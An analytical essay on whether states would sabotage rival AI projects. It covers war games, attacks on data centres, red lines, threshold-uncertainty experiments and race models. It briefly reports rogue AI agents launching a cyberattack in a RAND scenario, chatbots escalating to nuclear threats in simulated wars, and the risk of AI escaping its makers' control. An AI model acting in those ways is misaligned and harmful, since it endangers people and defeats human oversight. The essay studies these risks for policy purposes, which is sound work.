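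Organisers can also change the outcome by telling a team what to believe. In one AI Futures exercise, the Chinese team played a competent government that considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, which is roughly the attitude the MAIM proposal assumes a rival will have. The other human teams behaved as the players thought their real counterparts would. The AIs won easily, and one player thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. In another session, a worried and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. Two sessions prove very little, but they illustrate how a state can badly want to stop a rival and lack the means.

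### Teams that fall behind

The similarly named Intelligence Rising is a strategy game, usually with four teams that represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Its developers have drawn lessons from 43 games played over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time.

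These are open attacks by a follower, but it is hard to call them mistakes. Players know that the game is about transformative AI, so a team that fears the leader will soon have it is probably right. A real government could be just as frightened of a project that would have stalled. The game can show that people are willing to attack when they believe they are about to lose, but not how often that belief would be wrong.

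Some teams start to hinder their rivals much earlier. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris whose twelve players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories. Export controls are about the mildest way to hinder a rival, but in the moderator's judgement even they raised the risk of war.

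### What players believed about AGI

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), gives a more detailed account of an exercise in which players did not know how much to believe. It summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president at a meeting led by someone playing the national security adviser. American intelligence first told them that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. They later learned that a leading American company had passed a test, which it said amounted to achieving AGI, and had then asked for government support.

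The players therefore faced both position and location uncertainty. They had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company had done what it claimed. They also argued about whether the first country to have AGI would keep its advantage. Many wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to government data.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they meant different things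 by AGI.

Two advisers with the same intelligence report could disagree about a strike. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose, as before, that a strike means a loss of 20 and defeat a loss of 100. One adviser sees a 10% chance that China will meet its deadline and a 30% chance that this would be decisive. The expected loss from doing nothing is then only 3, so this adviser opposes a strike. The other adviser puts the two chances at 50% and 90%, which raises the expected loss to 45 and makes a strike look worthwhile.

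*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a rare experimental test of how much information about a rival's AI matters. In war games in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's military AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategies. Random assignment makes the result more trustworthy than an impression from watching games. But the AI was one military capability among many, and the information might have mattered much more to players if they had thought the AI could decide the whole contest.

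Uncertainty about who carried out an attack did matter in another exercise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series includes four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. The victim of covert sabotage would face the same problem. A saboteur may hope this doubt will prevent retaliation, but it could also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American AI project, for example, the United States might well suspect China first.

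### Misunderstandings in a simulated crisis

Other war games start from a crisis over Taiwan, with AI as one of the things that can go wrong. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes one that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in the autumn of 2025. Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, took part alongside political staffers from both American parties and specialists in China policy. His team played senior Chinese generals. With American and Chinese ships crowding the area, a Chinese commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences. The system had never been used in combat and had been 95% accurate in tests.

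Keating's team allowed the commander to use the system but required a human to approve any shot. Every group in the game made the same choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American ship, killing several people and bringing the two countries close to war.

The malfunction was scripted, so it doesn't show how often such systems fail. The players' caution is more informative. They were reluctant to rely on an unproven AI even when waiting for human approval might mean losing ships. Leaders who were equally cautious might also be slow to believe that a rival's new AI was decisive, which would make an early attack less likely. But a government that knew a rival was sabotaging its AI could easily blame that rival for an accident like this one.

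Players can also misread each other when no AI is involved. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation he helped organise with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Similarly, if Ostria paused its largest AI project to reassure Varland, Varland might conclude that Ostria had moved the work somewhere secret.

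### How much can an exercise establish?

A few runs cannot rule out an unlikely disaster. Suppose an exercise perfectly imitates reality, each run is independent, and no run ends in an attack. The table gives the highest chance of an attack still consistent with this record at 95% confidence.

| Runs without an attack | The chance of an attack could still be |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
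| 900 | 0.3% |

In an earlier example, a one-in-three-hundred chance of war was enough to make a covert operation a bad idea. Researchers would have to run an exercise about 900 times without a war to show that the risk was lower. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations across various scenarios, but the reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency cover only ten runs between them.

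The Republic of Agora (2024) reproduces a report on war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Chinese team faced defeat on the island in twelve games, and in seven of these it recommended using nuclear weapons. If these were twelve random draws from real crises, the chance of such a recommendation would be between about 28% and 85%. No exercise imitates reality perfectly, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the report warns against inferring any probability at all.

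Of the seven games in which China's team turned to nuclear weapons, three ended in global catastrophe, three left China holding part of Taiwan, and one left the two sides roughly where they had started. A government planning a strike on an AI project should expect a similarly wide range of outcomes and be suspicious of any plan that works only if the rival responds in one particular way.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a war game, especially one played only once or twice, is valuable partly because it shows how players reach their decisions. The Two Moonshots report is helpful in this way because it identifies the beliefs that made players more aggressive, though it offers little information about how likely an American attack is.

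War games are particularly bad at testing patience. If a game covers two years in four hours, waiting a month takes ten minutes. Players have given up an afternoon and doing nothing is dull, so they may act sooner than a real government would. They also don't risk a real war by attacking, though the fear of looking reckless in front of colleagues may make some of them more careful.

Most of the AI exercises also have a built-in threshold. The organisers decide when AGI arrives or what transformative AI can do, even if they don't tell the players. To study location uncertainty properly, they would have to run some games in which no decisive capability ever appears, without telling the players which kind of game they were in. They could then count how many teams attacked in games that had no threshold.

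AI models could play the war games thousands of times, but they may not behave like people. Keating reports that researchers at King's College London found chatbots extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated wars. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's war games, has seen similar results. Other researchers got calmer decisions by changing the instructions, so it is hard to know what even thousands of runs would prove about governments.

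### Iran's attacks on Amazon

In March 2026, early in the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

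Six months later, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the resources and data kept only at two of these sites. But most of its customers were running again elsewhere, because they had backups or could still copy their data. The attack therefore damaged the data centres for much longer than it disrupted most of their customers.

Iran carried out these strikes as part of its retaliation for the war. The data centres provided ordinary cloud services to businesses, and Iran has no frontier AI project that would benefit if Amazon's fell behind. Nothing about the strikes suggests that Iran was trying to keep the United States from reaching a decisive threshold.

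Iran's threats may have affected frontier AI more than its drones did. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles. By September the project was reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive, and no cloud company can honestly promise its customers that data centres there will not be attacked again. A state that wanted to slow American AI could conclude that frightening investors is cheaper than destroying chips, although the companies can build in safer places instead.

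### Russia and Ukraine

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that provides search, maps and cloud services. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. Russia reportedly called those strikes a "forced digital detox", which suggests that it wanted to disrupt daily life in Ukraine. The Ukrainian attacks disrupted daily life in Russia, where people had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. A few days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

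The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers, so these strikes probably slowed Russian AI. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global race because Russia is so far behind. A university aligned with the Kremlin estimates that Russia trails the United States and China by three to five years. A decisive breakthrough was therefore unlikely to come from Yandex, and preventing one was probably not Ukraine's aim.

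The damage may last because the supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, American designs that Russia cannot easily replace. This supports part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that attacks could cause long delays by exploiting fragile supply chains. It also suggests that export controls make sabotage more effective, because they stop the victim from replacing what it lost.

### What could such an attack do to a frontier project?

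Data centres are easy targets because they are large and cannot move. A typical one covers about 100,000 square feet, and those used for frontier AI can be much larger. After the attacks in 2026, it is hard to deny that a state with a supply of drones could damage one, at least if it could get the drones within range.

Stopping an AI project is harder. Suppose Ostria divides its computing power equally among five sites and loses one of them for six months. In the simple model that Cotra used, Ostria's software would improve about 11% more slowly during that time, for a total delay of less than three weeks. Varland would need to hit several sites at once to gain even two months, and some of them might be deep inside Ostria.

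An open attack might not be worthwhile even if it completely halted the rival's project for six months. If Varland estimates the hazard at 10% a year and does nothing useful with the extra time, the delay is worth about 1.6 units when defeat means a loss of 100, and about 16 when it means a loss of 1,000. Both values are less than the loss of 20 units from an open attack in the earlier example.

It is also hard to attack a data centre's AI work without disrupting its other services. At least two of the Yandex sites handled ordinary cloud services as well as AI. An attacker that only wanted to slow the AI would have cut off people's payments and maps too, giving the victim more reason to retaliate. Conversely, if Varland bombed one of Ostria's data centres during a war over territory, Ostria might conclude that Varland was trying to win the AI race, and attack Varland's AI projects in return.

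As precedents, these attacks matter mainly for their effect on public opinion. Wildeford and Delaney observed that the world would regard missiles fired at a data centre as an outrage. It may be less outraged after seeing several such attacks in one year. In the earlier game with a penalty for unprovoked sabotage, mutual restraint was stable because an attack on a peaceful rival lowered the attacker's payoff by 4. If other countries came to treat data centres as normal targets and the penalty fell below 3, the attacker would gain from an unprovoked attack.

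For now, the precedent covers only countries that were already fighting. Ukraine hit data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state, and did not suffer a nuclear attack in return, but it had been striking Russian oil refineries and air bases for years, and Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres first. A peacetime strike by the United States or China on a data centre in the other country would start a conflict between two nuclear powers.

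## Would red lines or better information make the timing safer?

An agreed red line could make the timing of sabotage safer by giving governments a limit to watch when they can't see a natural threshold. But the line has to come well before the danger, and outsiders have to be able to tell whether anyone has crossed it. Better information about a rival's progress should prevent some mistaken attacks, though it can also make rivals in a close race more reckless.

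### Choosing a line

In the example of location uncertainty, Ostria's capability score is 70 and the decisive score could be anywhere from 75 to 200. Suppose Ostria promises not to go beyond 100, and Varland promises not to attack as long as Ostria keeps its word. Neither government has to know the decisive score to keep this bargain. Varland can stop worrying about a hazard that changes every month and watch for Ostria to pass 100, much as it would watch for the decisive score if it knew what that was.

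The danger remains, because there is a 20% chance that the decisive score is below 100, in which case Ostria can win without breaking its promise. A line at 75 would solve this if Varland could respond instantly. If Varland needs two months, Ostria will be at 85 when the strike comes, with an 8% chance of having already reached the decisive score. A completely safe line would have to be at 65, which Ostria has already passed.

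Once a red line is set, Varland no longer needs to know which score is decisive but does need to know Ostria's score, so location uncertainty matters less and position uncertainty matters more. A crude limit that outsiders can check may therefore be better than one that tracks the danger closely but is hard to observe.

### Is an intelligence recursion the right line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as a red line, and think other states would clearly be right to disrupt one. They reject "AGI" as a line because the term means too little for a rival to know what it must not do.

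David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* that a government that waited for a recursion would be reacting at the last possible moment. AI that writes software by itself is an acceptable product, but the same AI might soon give its owner a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Outsiders would have to notice the change and respond in the short time between the two.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would be slow enough to leave plenty of time, and forecasts from late 2026 partly support them. Even the fast scenario that Kokotajlo and Erdil debated, in which ten years of progress happen in one burst, would take about six months. If Varland needed two months to react, it would have up to four months to notice that a recursion had begun. That is enough time for a competent intelligence agency with good access, but not for one that first has to persuade a sceptical government.

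A recursion may also have no clear beginning. Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none of them seems to justify a response. He expected AI to speed up its developers' research smoothly, and that is roughly what has happened since. If Anthropic and METR could disagree about a line that Anthropic had drawn, two hostile governments would find it much harder to agree on one.

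Small steps are effective because each one is a poor reason to attack. In the example, each point of progress beyond the line adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance that Ostria has crossed the threshold. If defeat means a loss of 100 units for Varland, each step adds 0.8 units to its expected loss. Varland would be foolish to accept a loss of 20 from a strike just to prevent one step, but 25 steps add up to the same loss as the strike. Varland's threat is believable only if both governments expect that ignoring the first step would invite the other 24.

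Abecassis also thinks the line is too hard to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something else the rival values, which is closer to blackmail and more likely to cause a war.

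Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that states can start with their own spies and move gradually towards shared verification, which could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. They argue that without the fear of sabotage, governments would have little reason to accept inspectors. This could work if the first line is something spies can already see reasonably well. A recursion would be a bad first line because it might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

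Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor, and a state could intervene long before anyone had a dangerous system. He accepts that the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier lines, so the two sides disagree mainly about which line governments could enforce first.

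A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. If better software tripled each chip's output every year, the permitted chips would do nine times as much work after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and would probably argue each time about how far. The limit might still delay progress by several years, which is more than most of the sabotage considered earlier could achieve.

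### Should the line be vague?

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about where the line is. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no one has taken down the American power grid to test that threshold. Laws also affect how people behave despite relying on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their lines through regular talks, and if talks fail, an early act of mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

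Suppose Ostria knows only that Varland will strike at some score between 75 and 125, with every score equally likely. Ostria would lose 20 from a strike and gains 0.5 from each point of progress. At 75, the next point carries a 2% risk of a strike, or an expected loss of 0.4, so Ostria goes ahead. The risk rises with each point that passes without a strike, and at 85 it is high enough that Ostria stops. If Ostria had known the line was exactly 100, it would have gone to 100.

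Ambiguity has therefore kept Ostria 15 points further back. But by the time Ostria stops, it has run a one-in-five risk of an attack that neither government wanted. A precise line would have avoided that risk. If each point were worth less than 0.4 to Ostria, it would never have entered the uncertain range, and ambiguity would have held it back with no risk of attack.

The power grid is closer to this last case, because a state gains little from damaging a rival's grid slightly in peacetime. AI developers, however, profit from every improvement, so they have a constant reason to move a little further into the uncertain range. This makes vagueness riskier for AI than the comparison with the grid suggests.

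### Do people hold back from a danger they cannot locate?

Experiments on climate change have tested whether groups can restrain themselves when a disaster lies beyond some threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

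The students first proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. They then chose how many chips to buy. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the exact number after they had chosen.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept or exceeded their pledge |
|---|---|---|
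| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three widest ranges, the disaster was almost inevitable. One group reduced its chance of disaster by 7%, and the rest did not reduce theirs at all.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down once the range was wider than about 16 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 refund. With a range of 10 chips, one more chip can cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a range of 20, it cuts the chance by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money even though the chip would have been worth €7.50 to the group.

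Their earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that players still cooperated when they knew the threshold but not how much they would lose by missing it, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. Across the two papers, groups avoided disaster about 85% of the time when they knew the threshold, and almost never when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

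In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested what happens when better information arrives during the game. Forty groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what was left if the group contributed too little. Ten groups knew that they needed $120. The rest were told only that the amount was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of them received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

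| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

Only the narrow warning seems to have helped. It clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Most groups that received the warning aimed for the middle of the range, although another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe. Only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe.

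For AI, a similarly precise warning would have to place the threshold between roughly 124 and 151, rather than between 75 and 200. No forecaster in late 2026 can come close to that precision. Negotiators might also set a red line at their average guess, as the players did with their contributions. In the example, that guess is 137.5, so there is an even chance that the line comes too late.

### Do these results apply to armed rivals?

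The experiments resemble the danger of a state losing control of its AI much more than the danger of a state crossing a decisive threshold and keeping control. If a state loses control, everyone may suffer, as everyone did in the games. But a state that crosses the threshold and keeps control gains enormously, whereas nobody in the laboratory could gain from causing the disaster. Governments are therefore likely to find restraint harder than the students did.

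Restraint should be easier with fewer players. A player in a group of ten who buys a chip receives only about a tenth of the benefit. If the United States and China were the only countries that mattered, each would receive about half the benefit of its own restraint and could watch the other more easily. Private companies complicate this, because a government that wants restraint has to impose it on several competing firms.

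The biggest difference is that the students could not attack each other or punish anyone who bought too few chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries have to do the enforcing themselves when fear of nature is too weak to deter them. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. The threat of sabotage is also a form of enforcement, but attacking a nuclear power could lead to the enforcer's own destruction, whereas restricting trade does it little harm.

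An agreed red line differs from the known threshold in the experiments, where a computer took the money automatically. A red line depends on a government carrying out its threat when it may have good reasons not to. The experiments therefore support making the consequences clear more than they support wording the line clearly.

Earlier calculations showed that uncertainty about the threshold's location can lead Varland to strike sooner. If Ostria's leaders behave like the students, that uncertainty will also make them less willing to hold back, so each government's behaviour will make the other's worse. Still, doubt about the location is better than ignorance of the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none.

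### Would a faster race be a safer one?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that one solution to uncertainty is to get through it quickly. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself alarm another that can't tell defence from preparation for attack. She argues that deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. The longer the uncertainty before AGI lasts, the more chances there are for a similar mistake.

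Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine. If rivals shared some of these forecasts, they might misread each other less. She accepts that the systems could repeat their makers' mistakes or produce false results that leaders trusted too much.

Hazard rates show what her argument needs. Suppose the uncertain period would last 20 years and brings a 1% risk of war each year.

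| Length of the uncertain period | Yearly risk of war | Total risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1% | 18% |
| 5 years | 1% | 5% |
| 5 years | 4% | 18% |
| 5 years | 8% | 33% |

Making the period four times shorter reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk rises less than fourfold, assuming the danger ends when AGI arrives. Some danger would probably remain, since a state that had AGI might fight to keep its monopoly. If that risk were 0.5% a year for the next 15 years, the faster path would be more dangerous once the yearly risk during the five-year race exceeded 2.5%.

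Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in another chapter that speed raises the risk. A government that thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it must strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and learn to talk to each other, but AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that people can't intervene.

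Earlier calculations support his point about mistaken attacks. After one alarm, Varland should wait for a second report unless a project near the threshold has more than about a 42% chance of crossing before the report arrives. If the report takes a month and such a project takes three months on average to cross, the chance is 28%, so Varland should wait. If progress is twice as fast, the chance rises to 49%, and Varland should strike on the first alarm. In Powell's model, faster shifts in power are also more likely to lead to war.

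Speed also encourages developers to take risks with their own systems. Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the companies relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers once had months to examine some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. He would put more effort into common safety standards and ways to verify them. He thinks the United States and China could agree on keeping humans in charge of AI and on protecting the most advanced systems from theft by terrorists or smaller states.

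Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the shorter forecasts of late 2026 are right, much less time can be saved. Cutting four years to two at a 1% yearly risk lowers the total risk by about two percentage points, and the gain disappears if the yearly risk doubles. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which is much closer than Kreps's assumption to what forecasters now expect.

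Her argument also assumes enough openness for governments to see published test results, the scale of training and signs of how much computing power each project uses. But she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. So far, AI development has sped up without much openness. Openness would be useful at any speed, so her case for it is stronger than her case for going faster.

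### What does knowing the score do to a race?

Openness also has a drawback. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with some level of capability and decides how much of its effort to put into safety. Safety work reduces the chance of an accident but slows the state down. An accident harms both states equally.

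Let *k* be a state's capability minus its spending on safety. The chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is zero, the outcome is pure luck. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. As *m* becomes very large, the state that is ahead always wins, however small its lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when the states know neither capability, only their own, or both. If the states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and still be likely to win, and the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In most races the first effect is larger, so an accident is less likely when the states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. In very decisive races between bitter rivals, the second effect can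 outweigh the first. In one of their examples, this happens once *m* is above about 6.

The extreme case shows how dangerous a close race can be. Suppose the smallest lead decides the winner, and the loser gets a tenth of the prize. With public information, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risks, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of an accident, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

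Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States couldn't check, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, intensified competition by showing everyone that the Soviet Union was ahead in space and that the race was close.

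In the model, states take the fewest risks when they don't even know their own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it win the race. Uncertainty destroyed restraint in the climate experiments, but the students there were uncertain about something different, namely how much restraint would prevent the disaster.

The model doesn't directly address sabotage, because its states can cause accidents but can't attack each other. The same information could affect a saboteur differently. If Varland learns that Ostria is far from the threshold, it has less reason to attack, even if Ostria is well ahead of Varland. If it learns that the two projects are nearly level, it may put its effort into winning, with the risks the model describes. Inspectors who reported both countries' exact scores might therefore prevent an attack but make an accident more likely. It would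 be safer to report only whether each country was below an agreed limit, since that would tell each whether it had reason to attack without revealing how close the race was.

### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Mazarr proposes an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes routine.

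The last part of his plan overlaps with Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Rideout also draws on what stabilised the Cold War, but it isn't a plan to win the race or slow it down.

These measures affect the decision to strike in different ways, and some of them mainly restrain the country that adopts them.

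| American measure | Effect on the decision to strike | Whose temptation it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack (Mazarr) | Lowers the gain, by reducing fear of being hit first | China's |
| Better intelligence (Mazarr) | Reduces error | America's |
| Keeping pace in AI (Mazarr) | Lowers the gain, because coming second is less likely | America's |
| Ability to retaliate (Mazarr) | Raises the cost | China's |
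| Resilient AI industry (both) | Lowers the gain, because a strike achieves less | China's |
| Countering AI-enabled weapons (Rideout) | Lowers the gain, because coming second does less harm | America's |

Promises are the easiest of these measures to make and to break. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, but they can still be useful without being fully believed. In the earlier game of mutual fear, each state should attack if it thought the other's chance of attacking was above one in three. If promises lower each state's estimate from 40% to 30%, they prevent a war, even though both governments still have serious doubts.

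Retaliation deters open attacks better than secret ones. According to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a victim may not be able to prove who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. Resilience doesn't have this weakness, because backups and spare equipment limit the damage no matter who caused it.

The two halves of the Rideout strategy are more effective together, at least if both countries adopt them. With a loss of 20 from a strike and 100 from defeat, halving the chance that a government's one strike will work raises its cutoff from 1.25% to 3.3% a year. If its own defences reduce the loss from defeat to 60 instead, the cutoff rises to 2.5%. With both changes, it rises to 10%. That would restrain a government with a moderate view of the danger, but not one that believed the most alarming forecasts of late 2026.

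Hendrycks and Khoja fundamentally disagree with this approach. MAIM works because AI projects are easy to damage, so they want governments to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, they would take this as confirmation of hostile intentions. Mazarr and the RAND strategists would see much of the same hardening as ordinary defence. This is the security dilemma again, since a government that hardens its data centres can't control how its rival interprets this.

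It may help to choose resilience measures that don't hide a project's size. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for a rival to see that a project was harmless. Spare chips, backup power and better cyberdefences protect a project without concealing it. They also do less to provoke an early strike, since a rival has more reason to hurry if it thinks its target will soon be hidden or dispersed.

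Mazarr's plan relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could take control of everything. He says a single profound threshold could change leaders' calculations, though he thinks his strategy could absorb the shock. The Rideout strategy depends less on there being no such threshold. A country benefits from being able to survive the loss of some of its data centres and defend itself against a rival with better AI, whether or not a decisive threshold exists. But neither ability would protect it from an AI that had escaped its makers' control, so a government that feared this most would still have a reason to stop its rival.
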